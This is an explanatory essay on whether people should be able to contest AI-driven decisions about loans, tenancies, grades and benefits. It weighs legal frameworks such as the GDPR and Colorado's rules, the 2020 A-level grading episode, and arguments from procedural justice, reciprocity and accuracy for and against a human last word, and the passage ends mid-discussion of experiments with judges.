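# Should people be able to challenge AI decisions made about them?

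## What it means to challenge an AI decision

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview, a home, a welfare payment or medical cover, and whose online account to close. Some of these decisions are wrong. People disagree about whether the person concerned should be able to have the decision reviewed, and whether a human has to review it.

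In a simple case, a property management company uses an AI system to assess its tenants' records, including their rent payments and any breaches of the rental agreement. The system rates one tenant as unlikely to pay, and the company relies on that rating and does not renew the lease. This example comes from the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an August draft under which the tenant could ask for a review by a person. The tenant is the *decision subject*, the person the decision is about. The company is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses an AI system to make or shape decisions. The refusal to renew the lease is an *adverse outcome*, a decision that denies, ends or worsens something the decision subject sought or had.

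A decision is *contestable* if the person it affects can challenge it and have it reconsidered, with a real chance of change. *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, written by the organisers of a 2024 workshop on government AI, defines contestability more briefly as the ability to challenge a decision effectively. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 submissions to an Australian consultation on AI ethics. They found no consensus on what the word means, beyond a shared view that contestability protects individuals and calls for the same processes as a challenge to a human's decision.

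*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes the evidence needed to trigger a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision, and ties contestability to the first, which is the lower standard. A tenant who can show a serious possibility of error should get a review, but the decision may still stand. The paper's definition of contestability covers only the information a person needs to demand a review. It treats whether anyone has to answer that demand as a background condition, although this is most of what matters to the tenant.

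### What makes a decision wrong

A challenge can allege different kinds of error, which *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines precisely. For the tenant, let *y* be 1 if the tenant would in fact pay the rent and 0 if not. The company wants to keep tenants who pay, so by its own standard the right decision is to renew exactly when *y* = 1. The paper calls that decision normatively correct.

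Nobody can observe *y* in advance, so the company picks a threshold τ based on the risk it will accept. It aims to renew when *p*(*x*), the probability of payment given the tenant's features *x* (such as payment history), is above τ. A decision is epistemically correct if it follows this rule using the true probability and the true features. The actual decision uses the model's estimate of the probability and the features on file, and either can be wrong.

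Suppose the company rejects tenants whose predicted chance of payment is below 0.8. One tenant's file lists a breach that never happened, and the model predicts 0.6 when accurate data would warrant 0.9. Rejecting this tenant breaks the company's own rule, so the tenant can contest the decision on epistemic grounds. Another tenant is rejected because their file, which is accurate, warrants only 0.7. The system worked as designed, but this tenant would have paid every month. Freiesleben and colleagues consider that decision contestable too, on normative grounds, although the tenant would need further evidence about themselves to make the case.

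Both challenges hold the company to its own aims. A tenant who thinks that landlords should not score people at all, or that 0.8 is too strict, is objecting to the policy itself. Huang and Grote treat such objections as matters of "justification", which concerns the use of a model on everyone it affects, and distinguish them from disputes over a single decision.

### Five things that are not a challenge

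An explanation gives the tenant reasons, such as the rating and the late payment that lowered it, but it doesn't require anyone to reopen the case. Bellovin, Dempsey and colleagues, who ran the 2024 workshop, treat explanation as necessary for contestability but not enough on its own. That seems right, since a tenant who doesn't know why the lease ended can hardly argue about it. Huang and Grote add that information can be useful without being an explanation. A note on how uncertain the model was wouldn't explain the decision, but it could help the tenant's case.

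Correcting data helps only when the data is wrong. A tenant whose file lists a false breach can ask the company to fix it, but a tenant with an accurate file and an absurd rating has nothing to correct. Colorado's August draft includes a similar case, in which a tenant with a spotless, accurate record asks for a review. The right of correction in the revised October draft excludes opinions, predictions and scores. Crenshaw (2026) welcomed this limit in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation.

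Opting out happens before the decision. The tenant asks the company not to use the system in their case and accepts whatever process the company uses instead, which may be no more favorable. According to the law firm Lowenstein (2025), California's rules don't require a business to offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision.

An *override* happens when a person inside the organisation changes the system's output, whether or not anyone complained. For example, a manager who sees the low rating might remember that the tenant's bank had an outage in March and renew the lease, and the tenant may never hear of it. *Human review* happens when a person reconsiders the decision after the decision subject has challenged it. Some of the confusion comes from research on human-computer interaction. Lyons and colleagues recount that an early project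 on contestability in that field concerned a system that evaluated psychotherapists' work. The therapists were expert users of the system as well as the people it judged, whereas tenants are usually only the people being judged.

An *overturn rate* is the share of challenged decisions that reviewers reverse. It does not count overrides, and it does not measure the share of all decisions that were wrong, because the people who challenge decisions are not a random sample of those who receive unfavorable ones.

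*Algorithmic recourse* is advice on what a person could change to get a better result next time, taking the present decision as correct. For example, a tenant might be told to pay on time for another twelve months, which is faintly insulting if they have already done so for ten years. Huang and Grote describe recourse as forward-looking and cooperative, and a contest as backward-looking and adversarial. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the facts change. A borrower who follows recourse advice becomes someone who will repay, while a borrower who contests a refusal maintains that they would have repaid all along.

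Recourse and contestation also require different information. Someone seeking recourse needs to know which features they can change, such as a job applicant who could do one more internship. Someone contesting a decision as discriminatory needs to know whether it depended on features it should never have used, such as race or age, which people mostly cannot change. A deployer that only advises people on what to change is in effect assuming that its decision was right. Huang and Grote conclude that a single explanation will not serve both recourse and contestation.

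Some researchers stretch contestability much further than any of this. Alfrink and colleagues (2023), whose account Huang and Grote reject as too broad, proposed a framework for AI that is "contestable by design": open to human intervention throughout its life, from the first design choices onward. The framework lists five features of a system:

- safeguards against harmful behaviour, for example a second automated system that checks the first one's decisions and flags disagreements
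- controls that let people correct or override outputs
- explanations
- a channel for requesting human review
- tools for scrutiny by decision subjects and outsiders

The framework also includes six working practices. Developers set limits before they build, let affected people debate the design, test the system during development, monitor it after release, train its users and submit to third-party oversight. The framework is based on a small number of academic papers, many of them without empirical tests, so its elements are better treated as plausible than as proven.

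Huang and Grote object that the information that justifies using a model on a whole population can be very different from what one person needs to dispute one decision. A more practical worry is that a deployer could adopt most of the list and still leave the tenant with nobody to write to.

### Who has the last word

*Final-decision authority* is the power to settle a case so that nobody in the process can revise the decision. Who holds it depends on who decides first and who, if anyone, hears a challenge. Tenants may still be able to go to court, outside the process, but few will get that far.

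| Arrangement | What happens to the tenant | Who settles the case |
|---|---|---|
| The AI decides finally | The system ends the lease and nobody can reopen the case | The AI |
| The AI decides and a human hears challenges | The system ends the lease; a reviewer hears the tenant's complaint and can restore it | The human reviewer |
| The AI recommends and a human decides | The system rates the tenant; a manager decides about the lease | The manager, at least on paper |
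| A human decides and an AI hears challenges | A manager ends the lease; the tenant sends evidence to a system that can restore it | The AI |
| The AI decides and another AI hears challenges | One system ends the lease; a separate system weighs the tenant's evidence and can restore it | The second AI |

An *automated decision* is one that a system makes with no meaningful human involvement. In *decision support*, a system scores or recommends and a person formally decides. The property company's decision could be either, depending on whether anyone there thought about the rating before acting on it.

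Decision support involves a human but doesn't by itself give the tenant a way to object, since the manager's decision may be final. It also makes an objection harder to prepare. The tenant would have to learn how the manager used the rating as well as how the system produced it, because a manager can misuse a good rating or make up for a bad one. Huang and Grote leave this arrangement out of their analysis for that reason.

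A person can be formally in charge of a decision without controlling it in practice. In *Challenging the Machine*, Landau and Dempsey (2024) reported knowing of no US federal agency that used AI, or planned to, for final decisions about individuals without a human, but they doubted that this resolved much. In their example, an automated system gives an applicant for a federal loan guarantee a credit score of 580, and the programme's rule allows approval only above 580. The loan officer must refuse that applicant and everyone who scores lower.

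More exactly, the outcome depends on the score and on whoever set the cut-off at 580, whom the applicant never meets. The officer has formal authority but no real authority, so an appeal to the same officer under the same rule would fail. Officers can also lose real authority without such a rule, through *automation bias*, the tendency of people to accept a system's output without checking it enough.

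It is harder to tell from outside who has the real authority. Colorado's October draft would presume that an output materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it matched the outcome. A company could rebut the presumption. Crenshaw objects that the presumption covers a trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion on independent grounds. The objection has some force, because a person's agreement with a score doesn't by itself show whether the score determined the decision. A better test for the loan officer is whether they could have approved an applicant with a score of 580, and whether they had any information besides the score.

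Much of the debate conflates the claim that a decision should be open to challenge with the claim that a human must settle the challenge. Someone can consistently accept the first and reject the second, and let the tenant appeal to a better system. The Australian principles that Lyons and colleagues studied called for an efficient process by which a person could challenge an algorithm's use or output, but did not specify that a human must decide the challenge. Colorado's August draft, by contrast, would bar automated tools even from assisting the reviewer. An organisation can also require a human decision-maker without offering any appeal.

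The claims need different evidence. The case for allowing challenges depends on how often decisions are wrong, whether wronged people come forward and what the process costs. Some people also value a hearing whether or not it changes the outcome, as a matter of *procedural justice*, which means fairness in how an organisation reaches a decision rather than in the result. The case for giving a human the final say depends much more on whether people judge these cases better than the systems do, and that may well change as the systems improve.

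### Where the legal idea comes from

The legal idea goes back to France's 1978 data-protection law. Article 2, in the version from the Sénat (the upper house of parliament), forbade courts to base a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile. The Sénat's earlier version barred public bodies and private firms from making such judgments on automated processing alone. The European Union followed with Article 15 of its 1995 data-protection directive, whose substance showed strong French influence, according to a later bill in the Assemblée nationale (the lower house). The directive's successor, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Where it permits them on the basis of consent or a contract, Article 22 gives the person a right to human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest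 the decision. In the United States, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that Colorado's law and California's rules on automated decisions both take effect on 1 January 2027.

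## The case for a right to challenge and a human last word

The idea has spread well beyond Europe. Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights*, found versions of it in Chinese law, in several US state consumer laws and in an African Union treaty that entered into force in 2023. *The right to human decision* distinguishes three forms of the right: a right to contest an AI's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out in favour of a human decision-maker, and a ban on using machines in some kinds of decision. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, objects that no jurisdiction has defined the right with any precision.

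A count of treaties doesn't show that the right is a good idea. *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision* (Shany 2023) mostly describes how lawmakers have justified the right and doesn't offer a new moral theory of it. Some defenders also include human involvement in their definition of contestability. Alfrink and colleagues, quoted by Huang and Grote, write that contestability protects people "by ensuring the possibility of human intervention". This definition hides the choice of whether to require a human, which depends on which of the five main arguments for the position one accepts. A sufficiently accurate AI reviewer would satisfy some of those arguments, but no level of accuracy would satisfy the others.

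### The A-level grades of 2020

English students take A-level exams at about 18, and most university offers depend on the grades. In March 2020 the government cancelled the exams because of the pandemic, and Ofqual, the exams regulator, had to produce grades without them. In each subject, teachers sent in a grade for each student and ranked the students.

Ofqual's model predicted how many students at each school would get each grade in each subject, using the school's results from the previous three years and adjusting for how the new students had done in earlier exams. It then assigned those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. If nobody at a school had earned the top grade in physics for three years, the school's best physics student in 2020 was unlikely to get it, however good they were. The teachers' own grades counted only in small classes, fully for about five students or fewer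 and partly for up to about fifteen. The model was a statistical formula much simpler than today's AI systems, but it put students in the same position as people judged by those systems.

On 13 August almost 40% of grades in England came out lower than the teachers' grades. Students could not appeal directly. Their school could appeal on grounds such as wrong data or past results that were a poor guide to that year's class, but nobody could appeal against the ranking. Two days before the results, ministers had promised that a mock exam grade could support an appeal. Ofqual published the criteria for these appeals on 15 August and withdrew them the same day. Students could also sit an exam in the autumn, which was too late for most university places that year.

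After protests, the government and Ofqual abandoned the model's results on 17 August and gave each student the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, later told a parliamentary committee that the basic mistake was to believe the public would ever accept the approach. The new grades were not obviously more accurate. The share at A or above rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%, and it's hard to believe that students had improved that much during a lockdown. So the episode is poor evidence that humans grade better than formulas, but better evidence about what people object to in a decision they can't contest.

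### The person knows things the system doesn't

The simplest argument is that challenges correct errors. It assumes that a system has only some of the relevant facts, that the person affected often knows others, and that some of the resulting mistakes will go unnoticed unless that person can report them.

Even a more accurate model can lead to a wrong refusal when a relevant fact is missing from the file. Take the earlier tenant, whose accurate file supported an estimate of only 0.7, below the company's threshold of 0.8. Suppose this tenant has just started a secure job, a fact *z* that isn't on file, and that 95% of tenants with the same record and a new job like that pay. The model's estimate was right given the file, but the company has refused someone it would want to keep. More training on the same features would not have prevented this. The A-level model was limited in the same way,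 since it did not take a student's essays or mock exams into account.

Facts that the designers left out may also be legally relevant. Landau and Dempsey give the example of a disability benefit for which the legal test is "medical necessity". An automated process might check a fixed set of factors, but they argue that an applicant must be able to present others that bear on the legal test. Otherwise the designers' list replaces the test set by law.

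People volunteer the facts that help them. A tenant will mention a new job but not the recent loss of one. A reviewer who accepts every favourable fact without checking it will therefore approve too many people, so a good review has to check the evidence and allow for what is missing. This limits the argument but doesn't defeat it, since courts and insurers deal with the same problem every day.

The need to correct errors supports a right to challenge, but not a human last word. Correcting an error takes a reviewer who can take in *z* and weigh it properly. Older systems with fixed input fields couldn't do this, so a human was the obvious choice, but an AI system that can read a letter from an employer might do it well. Human reviewers may also handle *z* badly, and *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019), which favours designing systems for contestation from the start, warns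 that human intervention might itself introduce biases. If an AI reviewer made fewer mistakes than a human one, anyone who cared only about errors should prefer the AI.

### Being heard

People also care about how an organisation reaches a decision, even when the result goes against them. The classic research began with *Procedural Justice* (Thibaut and Walker, 1975). In its laboratory experiments, students took part in mock disputes under different procedures. Winners and losers alike tended to rate a procedure as fairer when the parties controlled the presentation of their own side. Thibaut and Walker called this kind of control "process control" and distinguished it from "decision control", which is power over the outcome.

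Tyler (1990), in *Why People Obey the Law*, studied the question outside the laboratory by surveying 1,575 Chicago residents, many of whom had recently dealt with the police or courts. People's views of these authorities' legitimacy depended more on whether they thought the procedures were fair than on whether they got what they wanted. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) applies this work to AI. On Abiri's reading, people accept adverse decisions more readily when they get explanations they can understand, which show that the authority is neutral, respects them and has let them speak. Abiri therefore argues for a "credible second look", meaning accessible challenges, impartial review and effective redress.

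An obvious objection is that companies could use this to manipulate people. If a hearing makes people accept bad decisions, a company can win acceptance with a complaint form that nobody reads. An experiment supports this worry. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) had students do a task for which the experimenter set a target. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set it, some only afterwards, when it was too late to matter, and some not at all. Those who spoke too late still rated the procedure as fairer than those who never spoke did.

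In the same experiment, the students who spoke in time to affect the decision gave the highest ratings, so a chance of influence seems to matter, though it isn't all that matters. Tyler's later research suggests that having a say helps mainly when people believe the authority considered what they said. A process that ignores what people say can create that belief only by misleading them, and it may stop working once they find out. In experiments by Robert Folger and colleagues in the 1970s, some people who had a say and then learned that others also thought the result unfair were less satisfied than people who never had a say.

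This doesn't fully meet the objection, since plenty of people will never find out. The better reply is that acceptance shouldn't be the goal. A tenant has a claim to a hearing because the decision is about their home and they may have something relevant to say, and that claim would stand even if hearings made tenants angrier. This reply also sets a stricter test, because a company that wants to show its process is fair has to show that good objections change decisions. High satisfaction scores among people whose appeals failed wouldn't show that. The A-level appeals route did badly by this test. Students couldn't appeal themselves, and the rules for the one kind of evidence that ministers had promised to admit were withdrawn within a day.

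So the argument from voice supports a right to challenge with a real chance of success. It may also support a human reviewer, depending on whether people feel heard by a machine and whether they are right to. Surveys and experiments can test the first question. On the second, an AI reviewer that reads the whole complaint and answers each point has arguably considered it more fully than a tired official with four minutes per file. The claim that a hearing needs a listener who understands what losing a home is like belongs to a different argument, about reciprocity.

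### A judge who could be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that people should be judged by those who could stand in their place. They say this makes judgment a form of self-rule in a democracy. Their main example is the criminal jury, whose members know they could one day be defendants, whereas an AI does not face that possibility. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants.

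This argument does not depend on accuracy. In a follow-up, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) say that it gives a reason to keep some judgments human even if machines become better in every utilitarian sense. They add that role reversal makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. The point about mercy has force in criminal sentencing but much less in a case like the loan officer's, because an officer who must refuse everyone with a score of 580 has no room for mercy either.

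Two doubts apply more widely. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal is valuable for what it achieves, and that AI judges might achieve the same ends in other ways. On that view, it is necessary only while judges are human. For example, if judges' exposure is meant to discourage cruelty, a system with no incentive to be cruel may not need it. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would presumably say that this treats self-rule as a mere safeguard. The second doubt is how far the argument extends beyond the jury. A reviewer at a property company may own a house and never again face a landlord's decision. The roles could still be reversed in principle, but if a bare possibility is enough, it's not clear how much role reversal contributes to the argument.

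Shany offers a different argument from dignity in *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*. Shany argues that deciding someone's fate implies a hierarchy, so leaving important decisions to machines may suggest, "at least in the eyes of some", that machines rank above people. This argument seems weak. A speed camera doesn't outrank the driver, and when a property company uses a rating system, the tenant is subject to the company's power. Shany (2025), in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, puts more weight on the concerns that AI systems can't feel empathy and may treat a person as a mere collection of data points. The same white paper notes that people may have good reasons to insist on AI where it does better than humans, for instance in health care, and that they could frame this demand as a right too.

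*The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas 2024), which asks whether AI should replace judges, gives the fullest version of this argument. Tasioulas begins with Plato's contrast between a doctor who treats slaves, prescribing from trial and error and explaining nothing, and a doctor who treats free citizens, talking with patients, learning from them and persuading them before treating them. Tasioulas compares machine-learning systems to the first doctor and a good trial to the second doctor's practice. In such a trial, the parties guide their conduct by laws they can understand, and the judge reasons from the same laws and shows that the parties' arguments have been considered. Each side exercises and recognises what Tasioulas calls rational autonomy, the capacity to evaluate ends as well as means. The systems under discussion lack that capacity, so they can't take part in the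 exchange.

Real judges often fall short of this ideal, as Tasioulas admits. They rationalise their decisions after the fact, and litigants may find them no easier to understand than an algorithm. Tasioulas replies that human judges could at least meet the ideal, so it makes sense to hope for it. That is a modest claim, and someone facing eviction could reasonably prefer an AI tribunal if it were more accurate.

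Of the five arguments, reciprocity most clearly requires a human, since making an AI reviewer more accurate would not satisfy it. But if being judged by a machine wrongs people, a system in which AI decides and humans hear challenges still wrongs everyone who doesn't challenge. Taken strictly, the argument favours excluding machines from the decision altogether, not just a right to appeal. Shany's version avoids this because it requires only that people have the choice. On this view, someone who could have taken the case to a human but chose not to hasn't been subordinated to a machine. That seems reasonable, provided the person knew about the option and could use it.

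### Somebody to answer for it

A person with power over others owes them reasons for the decisions that affect them, and should take responsibility for those decisions. Both are hard to do when an AI system decides.

Tasioulas describes several ways an explanation of a decision can fail. The company may keep it secret, or nobody may know it. It may be in a form only an engineer could follow. It may be the wrong kind of explanation, describing how the system reached the result without justifying it. Tasioulas's example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the picture. A system may also give a good justification that had no influence on the decision.

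That last failure matters most for a challenge. Suppose the company writes that the lease ended because of two late payments, when the rating actually depended on the tenant's postcode. The tenant proves that both payments were on time, and the rating barely changes. Eugene Volokh, a law professor whom Tasioulas criticises, is content for an AI judge to give reasons that support its result, whether or not they produced it. But for someone preparing an appeal, answering those reasons is pointless unless they did produce the result. AI systems that can argue from the text of a lease or a statute justify decisions better than the pattern-matchers Tasioulas had in mind, but the reasons they give, like those humans give, may not be the ones that produced the decision.

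Another reason to give a human the last word is that a human can take responsibility for the decision. Tasioulas argues that a human judge commits to following the law, to deciding cases by it, and to each particular decision as the right one. The judge can therefore answer for the decision to the person it concerns, which Tasioulas thinks has value even for a litigant who loses and disagrees. An AI system can't make these commitments. Its designers and deployers can answer for having built and used it, but they didn't decide the case, and they answer to everyone collectively rather than to the person concerned.

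The A-level grades fit this description closely. Ministers had set the aim of keeping grades in line with earlier years, Ofqual designed the model, exam boards ran it, and teachers supplied the rankings. Ofqual maintained that no automated decision-making took place, because teachers and exam board staff had been involved. A student would have struggled to find out who had decided their grade. Later that month the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results, without mentioning the people who had designed it.

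How far this supports a human last word depends on what answerability includes. If it means correct and intelligible reasons, a good AI reviewer could supply them. If it means that somebody pays when things go wrong, the law can make the deployer liable for every decision without a human reviewer. Shany (2025) worries that the difficulty of finding a responsible person erodes the right to an effective remedy, but strict liability for the company would do much to solve that problem. Only the personal commitment that Tasioulas describes needs a human, and that person must have actually considered the case rather than just signed whatever the system recommended.

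Tasioulas is also writing about courts, where the state applies law in the community's name. A personal commitment from a letting agency's regional manager presumably has less value. Tasioulas accepts that gains in accuracy or efficiency may outweigh these values and expects the answer to vary from one use to another.

### Standards that people dispute

Many decisions apply a standard that reasonable people disagree about. When Ofqual designed its 2020 A-level grading model, it chose between two defensible aims: keeping grades comparable from year to year and giving each student a grade that reflected their own work. It could have made the model's predictions much more accurate and still angered students who thought their school's past results should not affect their grade.

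The argument assumes that no technical improvement can settle such disputes, and that a decision is rightful only if the people subject to it have some way to dispute the standard. Abiri similarly distinguishes alignment, which is about whether a system pursues good objectives safely, from legitimacy, which is about what gave anyone the right to set them. His main example is social media platforms, which gave people far more access to an audience but still faced a crisis over who had authorised them to make rules for public speech. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's content decisions, can make moderation more orderly, but Abiri argues that it can't justify Meta's power to moderate.

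This suggests a limit on what individual challenges can do. If the tenant's objection is that a threshold of 0.8 is too strict, a reviewer bound by the threshold can only reject it. The objection should go to whoever sets the policy, which for public bodies should usually be a legislature or a regulator. Individual cases matter more when the standard is vague. Nobody can write down in advance everything that counts as medical necessity or harassment, so reviewers partly settle what the standard means as they apply it, and people who challenge decisions help shape it. Abiri wants remedies to correct the rules as well as the outcomes, which would give a single appeal some effect on policy.

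The case for human authority here is strong, but it is a case for authority over the rules. If the community has openly chosen a precise standard, an accurate AI reviewer could apply it without taking any value judgment away from anyone. If the standard is vague, the reviewer makes some of the policy, which is a reason to want a person in that role, or at least to have people review the pattern of the AI's rulings. Accuracy doesn't settle the matter in that case, because there may be no agreed right answer.

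### A right of its own

These points don't yet show that people need a legal right to contest AI decisions, since a government could try to prevent bad decisions by regulating the systems. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, respond to US proposals that relied mainly on such regulation, including audits and impact assessments. They argue for adding an individual right modelled on due process, the American legal tradition that entitles people to fair procedures before the state takes something from them. They would extend this right to decisions by private companies, many of which are now of similar importance. They also observe that scholars had written much more about the GDPR's supposed right to an explanation than about its right to contest, even though the regulation clearly states the right to contest.

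Their main contribution is a way to compare designs. A contestation *rule* specifies the process in advance, while a contestation *standard* leaves the details to be settled later. A law can also focus on procedure alone or attach a substantive right, giving the person a legal entitlement as well as a process. Combining these choices gives four archetypes, which they illustrate with existing schemes.

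| | Mainly procedure | Substantive right as well |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | US notice-and-takedown system for online copyright | US Fair Credit Billing Act |
| **Standard** | GDPR right to contest automated decisions | EU "right to be forgotten" |

Under the Fair Credit Billing Act, a cardholder who disputes a charge has 60 days to write to the card company. The company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and it can't collect the disputed amount in the meantime. The Act also defines what counts as a billing error. Copyright law has an equally precise procedure. If a platform removes a user's video over a copyright claim, the user can send a counter-notice, and the platform then restores the video after 10 to 14 business days unless the claimant sues.

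The European schemes are much less specific. Under the right to be forgotten, people are entitled to ask a search engine to remove results about them that are, for instance, inadequate or no longer relevant, but the search engine has to weigh that entitlement against the public's interest in the information. The GDPR gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions, but it does not specify what the reviewer must consider, how long the review may take or when the person should win. When Kaminski and Urban wrote, regulators had not given meaningful guidance on any of this.

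A precise rule is easier to use and enforce, but it works best where disputes are similar, as with billing errors. Ofqual's appeal route shows how a precise rule can fail. Its grounds were fairly definite, but they covered errors in data and process, while most students objected to the method. A substantive right to a grade based on their own work would have given them grounds for appeal.

The comparison also shows that a right to challenge is separate from a right to a human last word. Of the four schemes, only the GDPR expressly requires human intervention. The copyright scheme restores a video on a timetable that a simple program could follow, and the billing scheme protects cardholders mostly through its deadlines and its freeze on collection.

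## The case for letting the AI's decision stand

People who want an AI's decision to be final can argue that, even if the AI is sometimes wrong, reviewing its decisions does more harm than good, because reviewers make mistakes of their own, help some people more than others and keep everyone waiting. This argument is strongest when a good system decides many similar cases.

### When a review adds errors

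Suppose 1,000 tenants challenge a refusal, and 50 of the refusals are wrong. A human reviewer reverses 80% of the wrong refusals and 5% of the right ones. This corrects 40 errors but creates about 48 new ones, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to about 58.

Suppose a share *q* of challenged decisions are wrong. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong decisions and mistakenly reverses a share *f* of the right ones. Review reduces errors only if *qc* > (1 − *q*)*f*. When the system is very accurate, *q* tends to be small, so even with a small *f*, review can add more errors than it removes.

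Contrary to a common version of the argument, review can reduce errors even when the reviewer errs more often than the system. Suppose the system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 300 wrong, an error rate of 3%. Again 1,000 people challenge, but this time they include 200 of the 300 who received wrong decisions. The same reviewer corrects 160 errors and creates 40, so the total falls from 300 to 180, even though the reviewer gets 8% of the challenged cases wrong. Review helps here because wrong decisions are much more common among the challenged cases than among the rest. Whether review adds errors therefore depends on who challenges and on whether the reviewer gets information the system didn't have.

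### Huq's argument

Huq gives the most developed argument against a right to a human decision. Huq argues that a right to some human involvement would be too easily satisfied, because humans choose the data and goals of every AI system. To have any content, the right must require human judgment after the system has classified a particular person. Huq limits the argument to decisions that governments make in large numbers and have enough past data to predict, such as welfare eligibility. This excludes most civil and criminal trials. Within these limits, Huq considers four justifications for the right and rejects them all.

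One argument for letting the AI's decision stand is accuracy. Under American law, people can demand a process with an acceptable error rate over all cases, but not a correct result in their own. Even the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt accepts that courts will convict some innocent people. Huq thinks that machines usually have lower error rates than humans on tasks both can perform.

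Another justification for such a right is that people have an interest in taking part in decisions about them. Huq replies that a human decision can be less dignified than a machine's. A powerful stranger goes through your failings, ranks you in a few minutes and may simply dislike you, whereas a machine is at least impersonal. The hope of mercy can't support a right either, because nobody is entitled to mercy.

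The person may also have information that would change the result, but an appeal can overturn a correct decision too. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016). An automated background check wrongly flagged her, and she couldn't get federal housing assistance until one conscientious person looked into it and found the mistake. Huq compares her with an imaginary Elizabeth Taylor, who appeals even though the system refused her correctly. A reviewer can't easily tell the two apart, so some people like Elizabeth win, and a benefit paid to them could have gone to someone in need. Some people like Catherine also never appeal. Huq considers limiting appeals to people who only just missed the cut-off, but thinks the same problem remains.

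Huq adds that new facts are often irrelevant because the law already limits which facts can count. If the system does lack a relevant fact, the deployer should add it for everyone, and correcting decisions only for people who complain may delay that.

It is hard to tell valid challenges from invalid ones when they concern someone's intentions or future conduct. It is much easier when they concern errors in records, as Catherine Taylor's did, because documents can often settle these. Repairing the system is also a poor remedy for someone who needs a home this month.

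The remaining two justifications concern the state's duty to give reasons and the wider effects of automation. Huq points out that officials often give no reasons, for example when police stop people or when the US Supreme Court refuses to hear an appeal. But the fact that the state often gets away with this is weak support for letting it do so more often. Huq accepts that human involvement might have wider benefits, by restraining harmful uses of state power or letting legal rules develop, but doubts that scattered individual complaints would achieve either.

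Huq proposes instead a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Huq uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians do, for whom it means that a system's probabilities match what happens, so that about 80% of tenants with a score of 0.8 pay their rent. In Huq's sense, the system must not rely on flawed training data, must meet the industry's usual performance standards, and should respect due process, privacy and equality, although Huq leaves the details to later work. In a later Psyche essay, *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, Huq adds that a mandatory audit or an ombudsman should enforce this right, because individual complaints give a distorted picture of how a system performs. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up the proposal as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

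Under this right, Catherine Taylor has a complaint only if the system that classified her was flawed, and a mistake in her own case isn't enough to show that it was. It is hard to tell someone who can prove a mistake that she has no complaint because the system was well made.

### Equal treatment

Appeals can also give people with identical files different results, if those who are persistent, articulate or well advised appeal more often and argue better. The Psyche essay applies this to the exam grades of 2020, when the International Baccalaureate, like Ofqual, estimated grades without final exams. Suppose a model favours students from wealthy schools. Wealthier families are probably better placed to challenge their children's low grades and have no reason to challenge inflated ones, so appeals would widen the gap.

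This argument is strong where people compete for a fixed number of places, since one student's successful appeal can take a university place from another. Elsewhere, it can leave some people worse off without helping the rest. Suppose a system wrongly stops ten people's benefits, and the four with the best advice appeal and win. Abolishing appeals would treat all ten alike, but it wouldn't help the other six, who need advice or an automatic review.

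Huq's main evidence on human discretion comes from criminal sentencing. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal sentencing guidelines, in effect a simple algorithm, no longer bound judges. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. But judges gained discretion over every sentence, without any defendant having to challenge the guideline result, so this is better evidence about giving officials discretion than about hearing appeals.

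### Consistency and the experiments with judges

Human judgments of the same case vary even when nobody is trying harder or has better advice. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, describe an insurance company whose executives expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55%. The book separates two sources of error:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

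Bias is the average error, and noise is the variation around that average. A fixed formula has no noise because it gives the same output for the same file, so letting its decisions stand avoids the variation between reviewers. The formula may still have a large bias, which would make it consistently wrong.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The appeal concerned a general convicted of aiding crimes by another army. Across versions of the case, the precedent supported either upholding or reversing the conviction, and the defendant was either a remorseful man who had worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who mocked the tribunal. The judges gave less weight to precedent than the law required and were more likely to rule for the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o followed the precedent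 regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, much as law students had done in the same experiment.

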